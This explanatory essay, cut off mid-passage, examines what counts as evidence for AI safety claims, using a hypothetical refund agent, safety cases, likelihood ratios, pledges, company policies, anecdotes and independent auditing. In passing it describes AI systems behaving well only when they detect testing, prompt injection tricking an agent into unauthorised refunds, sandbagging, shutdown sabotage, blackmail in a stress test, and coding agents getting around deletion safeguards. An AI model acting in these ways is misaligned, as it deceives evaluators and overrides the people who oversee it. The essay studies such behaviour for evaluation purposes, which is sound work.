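# What counts as evidence for a safety claim about an AI system: independence, realistic conditions and reconstructability

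## What is a safety claim, and when does something count as evidence for it?

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that a named system, in stated conditions, keeps a stated harm below a stated limit for a stated period. Developers make such claims when they release a product, companies rely on them when they use it, and regulators and courts sometimes have to decide whether to believe them. Most of the systems discussed here contain a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce text in reply to text. Many are agents, in which the model can also act by calling other software that searches files, sends messages or moves money.

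In a hypothetical example, an online shop has a customer-service agent that may refund up to $100 on its own and needs a manager's approval for anything larger. The supplier claims that the agent pays without human approval in at most 1 in 1,000 requests for refunds over $100. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for using test results to make deployment decisions, uses a similar hypothetical refund agent as an example.

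### The parts of a claim

The supplier's sentence states a harm and a limit, but it doesn't specify which agent it covers, which customers that agent faces, or over what period. Nobody can test it until someone adds those details.

If the shop's payment software refuses any refund above $100 that lacks a manager's code, even a model that can always be tricked cannot pay out such a refund. Without that check, the same model, with the same score on every published test, could be tricked into paying it. The safety claim therefore has to be about what Srivastava calls a configured system, meaning a model together with its prompts (its standing instructions), tools, permissions, data, safeguards and the setting in which it runs. Aviation has long taken this approach. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies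 airplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The hazards lie in the system's surroundings, so calling a component "safe" without naming its surroundings has no clear meaning.

The harm in a safety claim has to be an event that someone could observe and count, which rules out "the agent behaves responsibly." The claim also has to distinguish a harm from a failure that may not lead to one. In Srivastava's example, text planted in a document gets the agent to attempt an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 trials, but none of 60 forced attempts gets past a check outside the model. It would be false to claim that the agent never attempts such a refund, though it might be true that none is ever paid.

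Conditions matter because a rate such as "1 in 1,000 requests" depends on the mix of requests. It can differ between honest customers who ask once and fraudsters who rephrase the same demand fifty times. If the claim doesn't specify which requests it covers, the supplier can dismiss any counterexample. For example, if a fraudster talks the agent out of $900, the supplier can say the claim only ever covered ordinary customers.

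The limit of 1 in 1,000 also makes the claim testable, whereas no result could contradict "rarely". A shop that receives 20,000 over-limit requests a year can work out that the claim allows about 20 bad payments and decide whether that is acceptable.

A safety claim also needs to state the period it covers. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, a talk on how engineers justify confidence in a system, uses the example of the roadworthiness certificate that British cars need. It records the vehicle's identification number, its mileage, the test date and an expiry date. The car in the example passed in April 2026 with a nail in a front tyre, which the inspector listed as something to monitor. Everyone understands that such a pass describes one car on one day and that confidence in it declines over time. AI systems can change faster than cars do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured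 Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that the owner of an application often depends on a model that another company updates without notice. After such an update, the owner has a different configured system from the one that was tested.

A testable version of the claim might therefore be that the system completes at most 1 in 1,000 requests for an unapproved refund above $100. The claim would apply to this model version with these instructions, this payment software and these permissions, serving the shop's English-language customers, including those who try to cheat. It would hold for 90 days or until any component changes.

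### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers who build dangerous machinery defend safety claims with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to a series of British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. Until the mid-1970s, as Stroud recounts, British workplaces followed many specific rules, most of them written in response to the latest accident. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set goals and let firms choose how to meet them, so firms needed a way to show that their methods worked.

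The rail, nuclear, oil, medical and defence industries took up the practice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the British regulator's guide for its inspectors, describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something concrete, such as a test log. The argument is the reason the evidence bears on the claim, and people leave it out most often.

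For the refund agent, the main claim might rest on three smaller ones: the payment software rejects any large refund without a code, only managers can issue codes, and the software now running is the version the testers examined. A test log supports the first, a list of permissions the second and a version record the third. The main claim follows if all three hold and money can't leave the shop by any other route. That last condition is easy to forget, and a good argument states it explicitly.

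A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making safety cases stricter, distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, such as the discovery that the testers used last month's payment software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a bank statement showing a $400 refund that no manager approved. The paper recommends that people building a safety case look for defeaters and record how they resolved each one, because they tend to notice whatever favours the system.

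Small doubts about the parts of an argument also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a fragment, with only seven components, of an argument that an AI model would not help criminals with cyberattacks. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be near 70%. The calculation assumes that every component is necessary and that the doubts are independent of each other, and Barrett and colleagues point out that several separate arguments for the same claim could give higher confidence.

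None of this guarantees a sound result. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The nuclear regulator's guide has an appendix on the shortcomings that the Nimrod review found in safety cases. Excellent evidence can also support the wrong claim. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident in a modern aircraft caused by software failing to meet its specification. They trace the failures to the earlier step of deciding what the system had to guard against. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

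AI makes the engineers' format harder to use. Aircraft designers specify what a component should do and then check that it does, whereas AI developers, as Lee and colleagues put it, train a model and then discover what it can do. Because these developers usually cannot argue from the design, they rely heavily on tests of behaviour, and their safety claims depend greatly on how strong the evidence from a clean test is.

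### How much a clean test is worth

An observation is evidence for or against a particular claim, given what else is true. In a NASA paper, *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing is evidence by itself, using the example of a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock may be evidence that a rock broke the window, or evidence about what scratched the floor. If it was already there before the window broke, it is not evidence about the window.

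Probability makes this exact. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that evidence must do more than fit the claim: it has to discriminate between the claim and its negation. The measure goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Write E for the observation and compare how likely it is in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = P(E | claim true) / P(E | claim false)

An observation is evidence for the claim if its likelihood ratio is above 1 and evidence against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence either way, even if it looks impressive.

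Suppose testers send the refund agent 200 over-limit requests and it makes no unapproved payment. Suppose also that a good agent fails 1 time in 10,000, well inside the supplier's limit on the failure rate, and a bad agent fails 1 time in 100, ten times the limit. If each request is an independent trial, an agent with failure rate *p* passes all 200 with probability (1 − *p*)^200.

- The good agent passes with probability 0.9999^200, about 0.98.
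- The bad agent passes with probability 0.99^200, about 0.13.

The ratio is 0.98 / 0.13, or a little over 7. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A buyer who thought the good and the bad agent equally likely now has odds of about 7 to 1, which is 88% confidence in the good one. A more suspicious buyer who began with 10% confidence ends with about 45%. Exactly one unapproved payment among the 200 would have favoured the bad agent by a factor of about 14.

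The ratio of 7 depends on how often the testers assumed a bad agent would fail. If it fails 1 time in 500, which is still twice the permitted rate, the same clean result gives a ratio of only about 1.5. In practice nobody knows these probabilities to two decimal places, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend trying; they think "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. Even a rough estimate helps, because testers have to ask how a bad system would have done on the same test.

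### Three ways for a bad agent to pass

So far the bad agent could pass only by luck. There are other ways.

Suppose the bad agent can tell when it is being tested. Nine times in ten it recognises the whole run of 200 requests as a test and behaves perfectly; otherwise it behaves as usual. Its chance of passing is now 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.91. The good agent still passes with probability 0.98, so the ratio drops from over 7 to about 1.07. The same log of 200 requests and no failures now takes a buyer from even odds to only 52% confidence, instead of 88%. (If the agent spotted each request separately, nine times in ten, the ratio would be about 1.2.) The remedy is to test under **realistic conditions**, which match real use in every respect that could change the behaviour the claim is about.

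A supplier can also make a lucky result more likely. A sales team might run five separate batches of 200 requests and publish a clean one if it gets one. A bad agent will produce at least one clean batch about 51% of the time, and a good agent practically always will, so the good agent is only about twice as likely to give the team a clean batch to publish. The published log is genuine, but a reader who takes it for the only batch will give it more than three times the weight it deserves. This is why evidence needs **independence**, the separation, in money, authority and choice of method, between those who produce evidence and those who gain from its result. An independent tester can still be incompetent, and Srivastava writes that independence qualifies evidence but "does not make it correct".

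Testers can also miss failures that happen during the test. Suppose they score only the agent's final message to the customer. In Srivastava's example, the agent can give a proper reply after asking the payment software for money it wasn't allowed to request. If one unapproved payment in ten shows up in the replies, the bad agent appears to fail 1 time in 1,000, finishes the test with no recorded failures 82% of the time, and the ratio is about 1.2. The testers lack **reconstructability**, the degree to which an outsider can recover from the records what a system did, on what input, under which rules and on whose authority. Reconstructability requires a trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls, approvals and results in one run.

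The good agent would pass whether or not the test met these criteria. Each criterion lowers the bad agent's chance of passing by removing one way to get a good result without being safe. These ways are separate, so a fully independent tester with a complete trace still gets a ratio of 1.07 if the agent knows it is being tested.

### Silence, and who has to break it

Often a safety claim rests on no test at all, only on the fact that nothing bad has come to light. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an essay on evidence in AI policy, repeats the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This is true if nobody has looked, because no evidence of danger would then turn up whether the system was safe or dangerous. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the lack of evidence does not support the claim. But if people have searched in a way that would probably have found the danger, finding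 nothing is evidence of safety.

Most real cases lie in between. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke up on its tenth launch in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists that record among the reasons engineers neglected the warnings. Nine good launches were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of being lost on each launch has a 39% chance of surviving nine in a row, and a vehicle with a one-in-a-hundred chance of loss has a 91% chance, so the record is only about 2.4 times as likely for the safer vehicle. Srivastava's method gives claims in this position a separate label, "unresolved", and an unresolved claim about a serious harm blocks full deployment just as a refuted one does.

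People can agree about all of this and still disagree about what to do. Two buyers who accept the same ratio of 7 may reach probabilities of 88% and 45%. The burden of proof determines who must find more evidence and whether the system runs in the meantime. In British nuclear power, the operator bears that burden and must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. For AI, there is no agreement on who should bear it.

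Some people want evidence of danger before AI faces new restrictions. Casper and colleagues oppose this view but quote its supporters. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of catastrophic risk from future AI. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. These supporters have a serious point, because restrictions have drawbacks, no developer can prove that a system will never do harm, and a regulator who may act on any imaginable danger can block anything.

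Casper and colleagues answer that demanding evidence before making rules can be self-defeating, because rules that would produce the evidence may then never be made. They add that industries have used this demand to delay action, over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They quote S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

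The history justifies suspicion, but it does not show that any particular request for evidence is a stalling tactic. Nor is an argument wrong just because of its author's interests. Green's "always" is too strong. A demand for proof of safety can stall things just as well if nobody states what would satisfy it.

The disagreement is also narrower than the slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which require steps such as registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but not a process rule, because process rules produce the evidence. The article by seventeen authors reserves its high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, and itself calls for incident reporting and monitoring.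 The remaining dispute is mostly about whether governments should compel any of this. Critics of compulsion worry about paperwork, and about records that invite lawsuits and stricter rules. The worry about lawsuits is realistic, but Casper and colleagues use it to argue for compulsion. They quote standard legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, which suggests that many companies will not keep such records unless they are required to.

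In law, the burden of persuading a court and the burden of producing evidence can fall on different parties. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), people who challenge automated decisions in court often lose before trial because they bear both burdens. They need evidence to obtain discovery, the stage at which a court orders the other side to hand over documents, but they can get that evidence only through discovery. The online shop would face much the same problem if it sued over its refund agent. It has its own bank statements, but the supplier has the training records and test logs, including any batches it never published.

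## What do promises, policies, demonstrations and anecdotes show?

The online shop probably won't see the supplier's training records before it buys the refund agent, but it will see plenty of other material. The supplier may have signed a safety pledge and written a policy on testing. A salesperson will show a video of the agent turning down a fraudster, and someone on the shop's staff will have read an alarming story about a similar agent. The supplier may also publish a report on its own tests. All of this can be evidence, but often for something other than the claim that the agent wrongly pays at most 1 in 1,000 large refund requests.

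### Pledges

A pledge is evidence that a company intends to do something, or at least wants people to think so. It bears on a safety claim only if the company keeps its word and the promised action makes the system safer. Its strength as evidence also depends on how readily an insincere company would have signed. If signing and breaking the pledge have no consequences for the company, sincere and insincere companies will be about equally likely to sign, and the pledge's likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

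In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on safety, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. They looked for proof in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

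The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, so signing is weak evidence of how much a company did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments fit the first group's existing practices better. The study had no comparison group of companies that never signed, so it can't show how much the promises changed what companies did.

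The companies scored worst on securing model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%.) A zero means only that the scorers found no adequate public document. Beyond their commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights from theft.

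The scores could also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore a rough measure of documented conduct, but it is too low for a signature to count as proof that a company did what it promised.

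The latest large pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

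Wang and colleagues had scored five of the six companies, from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI. The sixth, xAI, had not signed the earlier commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges name a specific goal, state what evidence would show that a company had reached it, and let the public verify this. In December 2026 the six companies partly met these recommendations. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the later date.

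A company either has or hasn't hired an auditor, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company that sets its own minimum standards can also meet the January date by setting weak ones. How much an auditor learns will depend on its contract. So far the accord is evidence of what six companies plan to do.

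### Company policies

A company's own policy is usually more detailed than a pledge, but the company can rewrite it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each would require. The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development if the company could not keep the risk acceptable.

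Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that approach. Instead of fixed levels, Anthropic now requires a strong argument that the risk is under control. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the world could end up less safe. The policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a strong argument and that a model no longer has to pass a fixed check before release.

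There is a case for the change. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) notes that Anthropic admits it can't specify far in advance which tests will settle whether a model has become dangerous, and a rule built on the wrong test could give false comfort. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might do so if rivals did not adopt similar rules. The new risk reports, due every three to six months, may also give outsiders more to examine.

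Anyone who in 2024 cited Anthropic's promise to pause as a reason to trust its models of late 2026 would have lost that reason in February, when the policy changed. The change doesn't show that any of those models is unsafe. A published policy is evidence of what the company planned at the time. To support a safety claim about a particular model, the company also needs records showing that it carried out the plan on that model.

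### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows that something can happen. If the supplier says that its agent never pays an unapproved refund, one such payment disproves the claim. One such payment would also be evidence against a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, but it wouldn't disprove it.

One success helps the supplier's case far less. An agent that just meets the limit turns down 999 of 1,000 fraudulent requests, and an agent that is 100 times worse still turns down 900. So a video of one refusal is only 1.11 times as likely to come from the better agent, and a buyer who started at even odds should be about 53% confident that the agent is the better one.

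Even that assumes the salesperson didn't choose the video. Picking one video out of ten weakens it as evidence, just as publishing only a clean batch weakens a test log. An agent that refuses only three fraudsters in ten has a 97% chance of refusing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7^10), which gives the sales team a video to show. Alarming demonstrations have the same problem. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a researcher who runs it 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one alarming transcript. The transcript still proves that the model can misbehave in that way, but readers can't judge how often it does without knowing how many runs there were and how the researcher picked this one.

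Tests give weaker support to a developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to a claim that it has one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish only a lower bound on capability, because a model that fails a hacking task might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. In one test of a common type of software memory error, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the errors. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and information. It exploited 71% of the errors at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several, so the original 5% reflected the testers' setup as well as the model's ability.

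Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests of this kind cannot establish an upper bound. This is true if a bound has to be certain, but a thorough search that finds nothing is still some evidence that the ability is missing. They accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, for example because they had a version without safety training that attackers could not get. They are much less hopeful about a model that might do badly on purpose, since the testers would then need to outdo the model itself.

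### Anecdotes, from chimpanzees to chatbots

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978 many researchers thought they were close to talking with apes. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had also hoped to talk with apes, recorded every exchange between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim may have just kept signing until he got food or tickles. Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

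*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes similar mistakes in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. The paper argues that much of this research is too weak to support strong claims either way, not that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

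One of the best-known anecdotes about AI deception comes from the system card for GPT-4, the report that OpenAI published with the model. In the popular version, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be a blind person. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

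Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the lack of control conditions. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. A model that simply follows instructions would be expected to do the same. In other studies, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then to shut itself down, but they have no theory of what would distinguish scheming from confusion between the two orders. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, such as one with contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that a model has beliefs and desires. They compare a model to an actor whose gangster role tells the audience little about how the actor behaves at home.

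A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that controls are essential when a study claims that models tend to misbehave. The researcher said controls matter less when testers are trying to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules, since one violation is enough. This seems right, because one violation would not disprove the claim that a model almost always follows its rules. The researcher also defended an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, because the scenario had been openly presented as a stress test. The researcher thought the psychological words were the best way to describe the character that a model plays, which is also what users mostly deal with.

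Some people argue that if scheming could be catastrophic, society should accept weaker evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence. Both can be right, because a government may reasonably act on weak evidence of a terrible danger while still calling the evidence weak. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that apes were not improving every few months, as AI models are, and that it is sometimes better to publish early than to wait for every possible control.

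Later work supports part of their criticism. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a study in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. A follow-up by other researchers traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. Quantifying a behaviour doesn't always help either. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A study that finds a similar rate after training on harmful material would need to show that the harm, not just the oddness of the material, was responsible.

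Researchers can also collect anecdotes systematically. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. This is good evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, which contrived experiments could not establish. It doesn't establish how often, because the researchers searched for posts about scheming and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unposted. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion probably doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents. More people using agents might.

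Reassuring anecdotes need the same scrutiny. Suppose another shop reports that it has used the refund agent for six months without trouble. The buyer should find out how many large requests that shop received, whether anyone there would have noticed a bad payment, and whether the supplier picked the shop to give a reference. A flaw in an alarming story also doesn't make the story reassuring. The gaps in the TaskRabbit story leave open whether GPT-4 would have lied without prompting, but they aren't evidence that it wouldn't have.

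### From a test score to a published claim

A system card reports tests, so it looks more like proper evidence than a pledge or an anecdote does, but the developer chooses which results to include and how to summarise them. Samadi traces how OpenAI made these choices in the card for GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. The card included tests of how well the model could change people's political opinions.

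OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o was in text by having participants read its articles or chat with it, then comparing the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. For speech, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with uncompetitive Senate races, comparing the model's audio clips and conversations with human ones. The model's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the model's conversations and −0.72% for its clips.

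OpenAI then applied thresholds it had set in advance. Speech counted as low risk, and text "marginally" crossed into medium risk. The card's headline was a single persuasion score of medium for the whole model.

A reader can follow these steps in outline, but can't tell how the score relates to the threshold, because it isn't clear what "three of twelve" means. If the model merely had the higher average in three comparisons, the result is unimpressive, because two equally persuasive writers would each come out ahead in about six. If it won three by margins that would arise by luck only 5% of the time, the result is striking, since luck alone would produce fewer than one such win on average. To work out the label independently, a reader would need the participants' answers and the exact rule for turning twelve comparisons into one grade. Samadi considers the card relatively strong because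 it gives so much of the detail, but worries that more people will see the word "medium" than its qualifications.

Samadi also examines a more recent card, published by Anthropic in 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which a reader's impression can depend heavily on which number they see. The card reports tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. In coding tasks with the model's extended reasoning switched on, attackers had a 0.0% success rate even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and added safeguards, attackers given 200 attempts reached 50.0% of their goals at least once. The safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 12.0% to 8.0%, but over 200 attempts the rate was higher with safeguards (50.0%) than without them (42.9%). A salesperson could truthfully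 quote the 0.0% and a critic the 50.0%, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both.

Several people have proposed rules for such reports. Under STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that starts with chemical and biological tests, developers should disclose what they tested, how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. Samadi wants readers to be able to see exactly which system the developer tested, what it compared the system with, which safeguards were on, how hard the attackers tried, what rule turned the result into a label, and how much doubt remains. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to match their evidence to the kind of claim they make, because showing that a model behaves in a certain way takes less evidence than showing what inside the model causes the behavior.

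Published reports often fall short of this. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had reported what their models could do, but even OpenAI, the top scorer, missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses. The tests behind the reports have gaps too. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In that review, four of nine safety benchmarks lacked a definition of what they were meant to measure, and eight had no human results for comparison.

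| Kind of material | What it supports | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company said it intended to act | That it acted, or that its system is safe |
| Company policy | What the company planned on a given date | That it followed the plan for this model, or will keep the policy |
| Demonstration | That the behaviour shown is possible | How often it happens, or that other behaviour is impossible |
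| Anecdote, alarming or reassuring | That something may be worth investigating; with a full record, that it happened | How common it is, or why it happened |
| Developer's test report | What the developer found under the conditions it describes | Results under other conditions, or conclusions whose data and rules are missing |

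## Does it matter who produces the evidence?

Suppose the refund agent's supplier publishes a log of 200 over-limit requests, none of which led to an unapproved payment, and an outside laboratory publishes an identical log. The supplier loses a sale if its test goes badly, while the laboratory may lose nothing, so the shop has some reason to trust the laboratory's log more. How much more depends on the laboratory's ties to the supplier, which may not all be financial.

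### Kinds and grades of independence

Assessors who want repeat business have a reason to please whoever pays them. A supplier that pays every assessor the same fee can still choose a lenient one, so the choice of assessor matters separately from the money. The method matters too, because whoever picks the 200 requests can pick easy ones. Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone hears about a bad result. Even without a contract, an assessor who shares the developer's assumptions will probably miss what the developer missed.

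A university team with its own grant may still need the developer's consent to publish, while a paid consultant's contract may let it publish everything. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, hold most of the control over outside evaluations. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), these evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for them, and the company controls the terms in both cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the public rarely sees the contracts, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

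Srivastava proposes four grades of independence. The examples here apply them to the refund agent.

| Grade | Who produces the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system | The agent's own engineers |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | Testers who work under the same engineering director |
| I2 | An independent function with its own reporting line | The supplier's internal auditors, who report to the board |
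| I3 | An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A university laboratory with its own funding |

A testing firm that the supplier hires doesn't fit any of these grades, because it is external but wants the supplier to hire it again. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classes such contracted evaluation as second-party, between in-house evaluation (first-party) and independent evaluation (third-party). The external auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire under the White House accord will also be second-party if the companies choose and pay them.

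Under Srivastava's rules, evidence about a system that could do severe or irreversible harm can't come from I0 alone, and the person who approves deployment can't be the evaluator or the business owner. Nobody has yet tested whether following these rules improves decisions. The grades don't cover who chose the requests or who could block the report.

### Publishing the best of ten batches

Choosing the best of five batches of 200 requests already cut the likelihood ratio from about 7 to about 2. With ten batches to choose from, the bad agent, which fails 1 time in 100 and passes any one batch with probability 0.134, produces at least one clean batch with probability

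1 − (1 − 0.134)^10 ≈ 0.76

The good agent is almost certain to produce one. The likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.76, or about 1.3, so a buyer who started at even odds should be 57% confident in the agent instead of 88%.

Hiring honest outside laboratories wouldn't solve this. If ten of them each ran one batch of 200 requests and the supplier published only the most favorable report, each report would be accurate for its own batch, but the ratio would still be about 1.3.

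The full record would be far more informative. In 2,000 requests, the bad agent would make about 20 unapproved payments, and it would almost always make at least one. So even a tester who badly wants a good result can produce excellent evidence, provided the tester publishes every batch and outsiders can confirm that none are missing.

Shared methods weaken evidence in a different way. If two laboratories each draw their own 200 requests and neither sees a failure, the combined ratio is over 50. If the second laboratory instead reruns the first one's requests on an agent that always gives the same response to the same request, it is certain to get the same results, and the ratio stays at about 7.

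### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether assessors distort their results comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures the pollution. The original rules let each plant hire and pay its own auditor, but with safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

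In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to try another arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two large cities and randomly put 233 under new rules, leaving 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant a random auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants under the old rules paid their auditors about 24,000, less than the estimated cost of doing the work properly. Technical staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings under the new rules. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

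Late in the experiment, the colleges made the same back-checks on a sample of plants audited under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audits had falsely reported readings within the legal limit. For particulate matter, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors placed 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%.

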